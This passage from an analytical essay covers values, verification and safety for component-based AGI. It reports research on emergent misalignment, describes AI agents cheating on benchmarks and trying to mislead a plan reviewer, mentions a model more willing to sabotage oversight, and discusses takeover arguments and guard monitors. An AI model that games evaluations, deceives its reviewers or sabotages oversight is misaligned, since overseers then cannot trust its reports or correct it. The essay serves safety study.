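These results show that parts can interact strongly, but the parts are simple. They are mostly ways of keeping notes, summarising old messages, editing files and retrying, and they have little in common with PLN or ECAN. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote the improvements themselves, so people didn't need a theory of cognition to design them. Training can also make an added part unnecessary. In 2022, users found that a model solved more problems when they told it to reason step by step, and by 2024 OpenAI was training models to do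 this without the instruction.

Up to 2026, the most capable systems have got most of their abilities from training, with a useful addition from a few simple parts. Nobody has shown that general intelligence needs a full set of designed mechanisms, or that a complete set would produce the jump in performance Goertzel hopes for. But comparing these systems with Hyperon isn't a fair test of the designs, because a small group of developers did most of the work on Hyperon, while the companies that train the largest models spend billions of dollars on computing.

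Long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, is the strongest remaining case for adding another part. An agent can keep notes between sessions, but Goertzel wants its experience to become procedures, causal models and skills that it can use elsewhere. He proposes to test this by giving different versions of a system the same series of experiences, then measuring how fast they learn, how much they forget and whether they can apply what they learned to new problems. The same test could show whether a large neural network that kept learning after its release still needed a separate memory.

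## How a system built from components would acquire good values

Goertzel's proposed test would measure how well a system learns and remembers, but not what it would do with what it learned. A household robot that remembers where its owner keeps her jewellery could help her find a lost ring or help a burglar. What it does depends on its propensities, which Burnell and colleagues leave out of their ten faculties. The closest faculty is social cognition, the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately, but a skilled con artist would also do very well on a test of that ability.

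A builder who has assembled every component therefore still has to explain why the result would be kind rather than cruel. One possible answer is that intelligence itself makes cruelty unlikely.

### Whether intelligence brings good values with it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nobody should count on this. His orthogonality thesis, which Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed that April, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). He thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare.

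Mark Waser had taken nearly the opposite view in 2008. According to Goertzel and Pitt, he considered Friendly AI essentially inevitable because he believed greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. He cited evolution, human history and the economic advantages of cooperating. But cooperation is useful when the other side has something to offer or can retaliate. A machine that could do everything people do, and that people couldn't harm, would gain much less from working with them. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, thought it extremely unlikely that a vastly superhuman mind would care about benefiting humans, and pointed to how people exploit less intelligent creatures.

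Goertzel thought Bostrom's thesis might be true in principle but had little practical importance. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis" that systems at different levels of intelligence will in practice tend to have different kinds of goals. He expected that a superintelligence built to calculate pi and connected to the real world would end up with some less idiotic goal. Muehlhauser couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its own final goal was stupid. It would have to judge the goal by some other standard, and a machine that cared only about pi wouldn't have one. One reader commented that some people devote their lives to mathematics such as pi without being programmed to.

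The two theses are compatible, because Bostrom's is about which combinations are possible and Goertzel's is about which are likely. Bostrom's is enough to show that a builder can't assume a system will have good values. Goertzel's would be more useful if anyone knew the correlations, but he gave no estimate of them. He also admitted that he couldn't fully justify his belief that OpenCog would be benevolent "if raised properly", and called it an intuition.

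### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions describe what a proper upbringing might involve. They thought it impossible to estimate how much these would help.

They first ask designers to give an AGI the capacity for every kind of ethical understanding that people have. They then ask teachers to use every kind of communication that people use. They match these kinds of understanding and communication to six kinds of memory.

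| Kind of memory | Its part in ethics | How a teacher could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Past episodes | Judging a situation by similar ones | Acting out a scene |
| Sensation and movement | Feeling what someone else feels | Making a picture or sound that evokes the experience |
| Facts | Reasoning from principles | Explaining in words |
| Procedures | Doing right out of habit | Demonstrating an action to imitate |
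| Attention | Noticing that an ethical question has come up | Pointing something out |
| Intentions | Deciding when an end justifies the means | Saying what one is trying to achieve |

In OpenCog, for example, a human player would teach the system in a shared game world. The system would start with a bias towards seeking the teacher's approval, remember how she responded to its choices, and use probabilistic logic to apply the lessons to new situations. When it saw someone in distress, a perceptual component would direct its attention to that person's emotional state. It would practise sharing with its peers before anyone explained abstract justice to it. Its teachers would also have to follow their own principles, because otherwise its memories of their behaviour would conflict with what they told it.

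Much of this is still ability. A bully can be very good at telling what hurts someone. The desire for approval is a propensity, but a system that could deceive its teacher might win her approval without being good.

Goertzel and Pitt's suggestion about goals deals with propensities more directly. They don't want to copy human motivation, because people drop goals, pursue contradictory ones, misjudge what they are pursuing and often abuse unchecked power. Instead, they would give an AGI a few explicit top goals, let it work out subgoals, and have all of these govern much of its activity. To make a top goal stable, they would embed it in a network of related concepts, which might keep influencing the system in much the same way even if the goal disappeared. They accept that the system could still act against its stated goals, because other processes also affect what it does. Their OpenCog characters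 at the time had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but these weren't chosen to promote friendliness.

If an AGI begins to rewrite itself, Goertzel and Pitt want the early stages to go slowly, with people closely involved. The AGI would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others about its changes. This is almost the opposite of confining an AI to a box, because they think a system is more likely to go wrong if it changes itself in isolation.

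Several of the suggestions concern the AGI's social setting. Goertzel and Pitt would connect it closely to the internet, where many people could teach it at once through characters in online games. The AGI could pay more attention to players whom others seek out. This arrangement would reduce the influence of any one bad teacher, but a crowd can also teach bad behaviour. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after Twitter users got it to post abuse.

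They would also use the internet to find out what people value, and base the top goals on the answer. They want new tools for long discussions between opponents, because online debate is often shallow and people tend to talk to those who agree with them. Their model is a method that helped end apartheid in South Africa peacefully, in which people with conflicting views explored possible futures together in detail. People would work out the blended volition themselves instead of leaving the task to a machine.

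A community of AGIs with similar ethics could also correct any member that went wrong. They would need to understand each other's thoughts, which is easier when they store their knowledge explicitly. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that this protection would fail if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the others. It would also fail if the whole community had the same flaw, which is quite likely if its members share a design and teachers.

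The last two suggestions are about timing. Researchers should develop AGI and the theory of its ethics together, revising each as they learn about the other. They should also start early, while slower computers and cruder tools keep progress gradual. Goertzel and Pitt also consider an "AGI Nanny", which would police the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better. They don't know how the Nanny could come to power ethically, or what people could do if it behaved unpredictably.

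### Wang's case for education

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that explicit top goals would keep an AGI steady. Pei Wang thought that no initial goals could do this reliably. His argument, in the exchange with Muehlhauser, has five steps:

1. An intelligent system has to adapt to its environment without enough knowledge or resources.
2. As it adapts, it derives new goals from its beliefs, which depend on its experience.
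3. A derived goal need not follow logically from the goals the system started with, and may conflict with them.
4. Designers could fully control the derived goals only by controlling all of the system's experience, which is practically impossible.
5. Even a system with the right goals can do harm through ignorance when it meets a new situation.

Wang concluded that an AGI's values will depend mainly on its education, especially in its early years, and that education can't guarantee its safety either.

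The third step is the least obvious. Suppose a robot starts with the goal of pleasing its owner. She smiles when it washes the mugs, so it derives the goal of keeping them clean. After a year of practice, this goal has a high priority of its own. A mug she loves has a crack that collects dirt, so the robot throws it away. The robot has not malfunctioned, and people change in a similar way when they take up running to lose weight and keep running long after they have lost it.

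Wang compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought designers might be able to guarantee safety by fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources, but the result would be an ordinary computer, not an intelligent one. He expected researchers to learn how to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", so they couldn't work out the theory first.

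This is a good argument against a guarantee that covers everything an AGI might do, but a weaker one against a guarantee about one output. The few lines of code that kept the heater below 25 degrees worked no matter what program was behind them or how much that program learned.

Readers of the exchange disagreed about how reassuring the comparison with children is. One wrote that children routinely grow up to be awful people, even though they have predictable drives and physical limits that an AGI would lack. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people. In a further comment, a reader asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

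Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as a means to something else, would change with experience. But he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals because, as Bostrom had pointed out, an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it continues to want it. Muehlhauser also thought that the more knowledge and resources an agent has, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. If a superintelligence's only final goal is to play through Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, people can't predict every jump, but they can be fairly confident that it will finish.

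Wang did not answer this point. He wrote that both men had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would be a poor use of their time.

Muehlhauser's reply assumes that the agent separates its final goals from its other goals and thinks ahead about what it will want. NARS might not do this. Because priorities in its memory fade, an initial goal could lose its influence before the system considered protecting it. Goertzel accepted that some strategies would help a wide range of agents, but he objected more broadly that the AGIs people actually build would not necessarily adopt them.

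Education is risky on either view. If Wang is right, the system may lose good values as it has new experiences. If Muehlhauser is right, teachers have to instill good values before the system is capable enough to protect its goals, because it would protect bad ones just as well.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun's 2022 architecture puts the most basic values in its cost module, as hard-wired terms that training can't change. These terms act like pain, hunger and curiosity in an animal. LeCun suggested that designers could also include a term that favours seeing joy in nearby people, to give the machine a kind of empathy. If the system always chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, experience can't teach it to drop one of these terms.

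This addresses Wang's worry about derived goals, but somebody has to write a specification that turns "joy in nearby people" into something a computer can calculate. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the solar system with smiling faces shows how this can go wrong.

The fixed terms also depend on parts that learn. Suppose a kitchen robot has a term that adds 1,000 to the cost of any plan that brings a knife within 30 centimetres of a person. If its perception network mistakes a child in a dinosaur costume for a toy, the term adds nothing and fails to protect the child, even though nobody has altered it. Planning can make such errors more dangerous, because a system that searches for the lowest-cost plan will tend to find plans whose cost it has underestimated. Fixed terms are therefore more dependable for quantities that sensors can measure directly, such as a robot's grip force, than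 for human happiness.

### Emergent misalignment

Neither Wang nor Goertzel could test education on a capable AGI. Large language models have made a related experiment possible, because their developers teach them how to behave by training them on examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI. (The first author is Miles Wang, not Pei Wang.)

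They also tested eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

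The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so it didn't depend on undoing that training. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a number, so the model had not simply copied malicious text.

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many characters during its initial training, including bad ones. A bad character is more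 likely to give wrong advice about cars, so training on wrong advice strengthens that character, along with its other behavior.

This is an example of Pei Wang's third step. The lesson was about cars, but the model learned something much broader that does not follow from it.

Training that has gone wrong is also hard to detect. When a quarter of the answers in the health data were subtly wrong, the model became misaligned. When only 5% were wrong, it gave no misaligned answers in the test, but the pattern associated with bad characters had already become more active. Another model, which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, also scored zero for misalignment on the test, yet it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

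The same experiments suggested that misalignment might be easy to correct. After the researchers trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they instead trained it on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, the figure was 0.5%.

Later studies make both the damage and the repair look less predictable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) says that researchers have found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that an affected model may still refuse openly harmful requests. But in an experiment reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary conversations made up half of the training data, and only one of six models showed significant misalignment, at about 18%.

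*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the quick repair. In its experiments, too, a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length. Once that difference was removed, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. OpenAI's result may have had a different cause, but this finding is a reason not to assume that 120 examples removed the underlying tendency.

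Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that different judges can give the same answers quite different misalignment scores, and that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also says the cause of the effect is still contested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied a good deal between questions, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would go wrong. What a model learns from training therefore seems to depend partly on what it was like beforehand, as it does with people.

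### Automated teachers

If bad lessons can spread so widely, good ones might too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or use the benchmark questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following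 instructions. They also kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents.

For reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), the best methods closed 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. They closed 82% of the gap for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations. However, when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, apparently because the narrow test led to narrow learning.

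Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the automated researchers could learn from roughly 150 attempts and count only the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

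In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. The 65% also comes from the audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score.

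An automated teacher has propensities of its own. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

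The method also needs a known problem and a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a benchmark for, and that problems that appear only during days of work would take much longer to study. Choosing the benchmarks is again a form of specification, although far less ambitious than defining benevolence.

### From language models to NARS and OpenCog

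The explanation based on bad characters depends on a model's initial training on human writing. A NARS system without that training would have neither villains nor decent people to imitate, so its teachers would have to supply much of what GPT-4o picked up from books and websites.

NARS also handles evidence differently. If 6,000 consistent lessons have taught it that some kind of action is acceptable, that belief has a frequency of 1. By Pei Wang's formula, 120 contrary lessons would lower the frequency only to 6,000/6,120, or about 0.98. The same number of examples was enough to change nearly all of GPT-4o's misaligned answers. The values NARS has learned, good or bad, might therefore be harder to change. However, this calculation covers only one belief, and changes in the system's priorities or other beliefs could alter its behaviour much faster.

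The results are more directly relevant to Goertzel's recent designs, which use large language models. If narrow training gave such a model a bad character, the model could pass bad suggestions to the other components. People could at least read the explicit goals in the Atomspace and compare them with what the system did. But Goertzel and Pitt say that OpenCog also has implicit goals, which are habitual patterns of activity, and those would be harder to find.

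The automated study relied on training runs that took half an hour. A teacher who spent years raising a baby AGI could not try 150 upbringings one after another, but she could save a copy at each stage and try different lessons on different copies. She would still have to find out whether the lessons lasted. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the systems that Goertzel and Pei Wang had in mind would never stop learning.

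## Verifying a system part by part

Neither education nor hard-wired costs can guarantee how a whole mind will behave, but an engineer might still prove something about each part and combine the proofs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) suggested this for AI with a "componentized architecture", which has separate modules for jobs such as predicting events, estimating the present situation and choosing actions. The paper argued that even very large systems could have some safety guarantees if researchers understood how to extend proofs from parts to whole systems.

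Verifying a system part by part is attractive partly because it leaves fewer states to check. If three parts each have 1,000 possible states, an engineer has 3,000 states to check when she examines the parts separately and a billion combinations when she examines them together.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

It is rarely possible to prove much about a part in isolation, because its behaviour depends on what the other parts send it. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli addressed this problem with assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) explains that each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. In the simplest case, if part 1 ensures B whenever A holds, and part 2 ensures A, the whole system ensures B.

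Suppose a hospital has a cart that carries medicines between wards. A large neural network plans the route and sends speed commands, and nobody can predict what it will send. The commands pass through a speed limiter, which is a few lines of code between the planner and the motor. The limiter passes on any number from 0 to 2 metres per second. It replaces a higher number with 2, and anything else, including a garbled or missing message, with 0. The proof has three steps:

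1. If the motor receives only commands from 0 to 2 (A), the cart never goes faster than 2.1 metres per second on a level floor (B).
2. The limiter sends only commands from 0 to 2, whatever the planner sends it, so A holds.
3. The cart therefore never goes faster than 2.1 metres per second on a level floor.

Like the proof about the heater, this one holds whatever the planner does, as long as the planner can control the motor only through the limiter and can't rewrite the limiter. The proof doesn't apply on a ramp, where the cart could roll faster than the motor drives it.

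We can now assume the speed limit holds in another proof. Suppose a sensor detects anything within 2 metres of the front of the cart and a second piece of code applies the brakes 0.2 seconds later. At 2.1 metres per second, the cart travels 0.42 metres before braking starts. If the brakes reduce its speed by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs another 1.47 metres to stop. The total is 1.89 metres, so the cart stops 11 centimetres short of a stationary obstacle, but it could still hit a child who steps out one metre ahead.

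None of this shows that the cart is going to the right place. The planner could send insulin to the wrong ward, or drive the cart in circles all night, without breaking the speed limit. The hospital could prevent wrong deliveries by adding a lock that opens only in the ward named on the prescription, but the cart might still never get there. Guards like these only block actions, so the planner can still do its job badly.

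### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general intelligence has to belong to a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which agents are only one kind of product among many. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), summarize the argument. People create AI systems through research and development, and AI can automate more and more of the tasks involved. Eventually, automated developers could provide any new service people need. If someone asked for a translator for a newly recorded language, other services would build and test one. Generality would come from this development process, so no single service would need to be general.

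*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Some of these bounds are easy to guarantee. For example, ordinary code can stop a translation program after ten seconds, however the program works internally. But checking that the translation is accurate takes another translation program or a person who knows both languages.

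### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

Drexler's services have no fixed arrangement. In December 2022, Dalrymple proposed a more definite structure, the Open Agency Architecture, which separates understanding a problem, devising a plan, examining the plan and carrying it out. People and AI systems would first write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a list of outcomes to avoid. An AI would then search for a plan, and a verifier would check the plan against the model and the list before anyone acted on it. Each stage would produce something people can inspect before the next begins.

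Dalrymple hypothesized that a list of constraints people can understand would be enough to prevent catastrophe, even though it would leave out most of what people value. This is much less demanding than extrapolated volition, but any guarantee would depend on the world model.

Much of this plan became Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was to develop a "gatekeeper" AI that other organisations could use to build products with safety guarantees. It had three parts, two of which have changed a great deal.

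| Part | Original plan | What ARIA did by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to store and check them | Widened the aims and added money from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit to train AI that could use the tools | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Products for fields such as energy networks and clinical trials | Dropped the planned second phase and moved to cybersecurity |

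The tools part includes 22 projects on theory. The applications part began with nine teams, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first change. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ARIA no longer needed to pay a team to develop abilities that would probably arrive anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

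The second change is less encouraging. The applications were meant to show that people could use powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open-ended chat. ARIA says that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Ammann's revised statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

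Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a test case. These systems once used dedicated wires but now often communicate over the internet. A firewall resembles the speed limiter. It can guarantee that only permitted messages reach an old and vulnerable control system, but not that those messages are sensible.

There is good evidence that verified parts can protect a system that also contains unverified ones. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS that built verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a helicopter. Expert attackers couldn't break the software, even in a test where they started with access to another part of the helicopter's computer system.

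HACMS did not show that verification could be cheap. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues that AI is making it cheaper. In a 2025 benchmark of over 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. AI also helped translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original data. That property is unusually easy to state, and Ammann accepts that finding the right specification for a real system is still hard.

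The programme's own results so far are mostly theory and preparation. Capucci and Myers, both funded by ARIA, proved a general rule for combining assume-guarantee proofs. It covers machines that move in steps, machines with random behaviour and systems that change continuously, but they leave practical software to later work. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA has not yet reported a gatekeeper controlling anything like a power grid. Its revised plan still includes gatekeeper systems, each with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof of how the three behave together.

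### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to separate prediction from action. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system is supposed to consider several theories instead of settling on the most likely one.

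Bengio and his colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 90%, implies that a new pesticide has a 0.1% chance of poisoning a river. A second theory, with a probability of 10%, implies a 20% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. A guard with a 1% limit would block the pesticide, but would allow it if it used only the more likely theory.

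In assume-guarantee terms, the guard keeps the risk of each action below the limit, assuming its probabilities are accurate. Nobody has proved that a trained network's probabilities are accurate. An engineer can verify the cart's limiter because it is far simpler than the planner it restrains. Scientist AI would be much harder to verify because it would have to understand the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does.

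The separation is also easy to undo. Anyone could ask a sufficiently good predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. The combined system would behave as an agent, even though the predictor itself would have no goals. A guarantee therefore has to cover who may question the predictor and how they may use its answers.

### Learned parts without a precise interface

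The limiter's assumption is a range of numbers, but assumptions and guarantees are much harder to write for a network that processes photographs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider a car that must stop at red lights. Engineers can use existing methods to verify one guarantee, that the car stops within three seconds if the camera network reports "red". A second guarantee would be that the network reports "red" whenever the light is red, but nobody has formally defined which images show a red light.

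They propose finding regions of similar inputs in which a verifier can prove that the network always gives the same answer. If an input falls outside these regions, the car takes a fail-safe action. They tested the search on a network for avoiding collisions between drones and found 125 regions in which the network never gave wrong advice and 52 in which it never gave one particular kind of wrong advice. However, that network took five numbers as input, while a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. If most of what a camera sees fell outside the proved regions, the car would keep stopping.

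Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) later developed a method that avoids analysing the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, they apply it to an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They analyse only the controller and the aircraft's movement, working backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway to calculate which sequences of position estimates could lead there. A monitor can then check for those sequences while the aircraft is moving.

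This answers the objection well when a network's output has a physical meaning. The monitor doesn't know the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject some sequences that would have been harmless, and Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate how often this would happen. But the method works backwards from a clearly defined failure, and harmful advice from a chatbot has no clear definition.

### Harm from parts that meet their specifications

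Correct parts can form a dangerous system even when their interfaces are precise. Suppose the hospital buys ten carts, each proven never to draw more than 1 kilowatt while charging. The ward's circuit can supply 8 kilowatts. One night all ten carts charge together, the circuit fails and the ventilators lose power, although every cart has met its specification.

Assume-guarantee reasoning would have exposed this problem if anyone had tried to prove that the whole system stays within 8 kilowatts. Ten guarantees of at most 1 kilowatt each only imply a total of at most 10, so the proof would have failed. The logic of combining proofs is sound, but somebody has to specify which property of the whole system to prove, and people may not think of it until after an accident.

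This has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a large investor's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. US share prices fell steeply within minutes before recovering. US regulators found that the interaction had played a large part in the crash, though nobody had designed either kind of program to cause a crash.

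Statistical guarantees can also fail when one part chooses the inputs that another part is judged on. Suppose tests show that a world model correctly predicts the results of 99% of randomly chosen plans, and a planner then compares 10,000 plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. As in LeCun's design, the search favours plans that look better than they are, so the planner is more likely than a random choice to pick one of the 100 or so with wrong predictions. Each part performs as tested, but the tests measured the world model's accuracy on random plans, and the planner doesn't choose at random. A bound on the model's error that covers every plan would avoid this, but it is much harder to obtain than a good average.

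### Competition from undivided agents

A divided system may be safer and still lose customers to an agent that does everything itself. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would win because they don't have to wait for people to approve each step and can choose what to investigate next. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) favours combining controllable AI tools into larger systems under human oversight. But Aguirre reports that the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". He doesn't expect the market to choose tools. He wants governments to cap the computing power that AI systems use and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most autonomous and capable systems.

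Drexler replies that services can do the same productive work, including improving AI. His argument is most convincing for jobs that people can describe in advance, such as designing a bridge. It is less convincing when an investor wants a machine to make money by whatever means it can find, since deciding what to do is most of that job.

How much a division slows a system also depends on the kind of guard. A speed limiter delays each command by a tiny fraction of a second, which customers would hardly notice. Waiting for a committee to approve a plan could take weeks. ARIA's revised programme divides the work in a way that companies may keep using even under competition. Many ordinary AI agents write the code and the proofs, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects them. The agents keep their speed, and the arrangement becomes more useful as they improve. But it works only where someone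 can write a specification, and it doesn't stop a company from releasing an agent without a checker.

### Tightly coupled parts

In the cart, influence runs one way, from the planner through the limiter to the motor. Proofs are harder when parts depend on each other. Suppose two carts share a corridor, and each stays on its own side as long as the other does. This doesn't prove that either will, because both conditions would also be true if both carts strayed. The engineer has to reason one moment at a time. If both carts start on their own sides, and each stays there for the next moment whenever the other has done so up to now, neither can be the first to stray.

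*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) presents a method for networks in which every part may affect every other, which it describes as harder to handle than chains. The method is for systems that obey linear equations and whose parts affect each other only weakly.

Goertzel wants OpenCog's mechanisms to have access to each other's internal states, because cognitive synergy, in which mechanisms help each other past bottlenecks, requires it. An assume-guarantee proof is simple because it ignores those states and considers only what passes between the parts. Twenty mechanisms in a chain have 19 connections to describe. If each can affect every other, there are 380, and a mechanism that changes a goal in the Atomspace may change what all the others do next. The engineer could write an assumption for every connection,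 but she would have to revise many of them whenever a mechanism learned something new. She would also learn less from proofs about individual mechanisms the more those mechanisms contribute by working together.

Some component-based designs are therefore easier to verify than others. The Common Model of Cognition should be easier than OpenCog, because its modules communicate only through a small working memory, and an engineer could check what each one writes there. With OpenCog, she could still put a speed limiter between the system and a robot's wheels, but in her proof she would treat everything behind the limiter as a single untrusted part, as she would a large neural network.

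## Whether to wait for a proof before building

Nobody can yet prove what a general intelligence will try to do in the way an engineer can prove that a hospital cart never exceeds its speed limit. People who could build such a system therefore have to decide whether to go ahead without a proof. In 2010, many supporters of the Singularity Institute believed that building it without one would very probably kill everyone. Goertzel called this the "Scary Idea". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself.

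### The argument for waiting

Goertzel's version, in his IEET essay, has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift quickly towards values that have little respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
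4. A hard takeoff from a design without a proof of friendliness would very probably produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

If all four premises are true, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof will probably set off a takeoff that will probably end humanity. Goertzel agreed that this follows. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but had much less confidence in the other three.

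Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for that view.

### Random minds and trained minds

Goertzel argues against the first premise in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, saying that nobody will build an AGI by picking a mind at random. He expects people to build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

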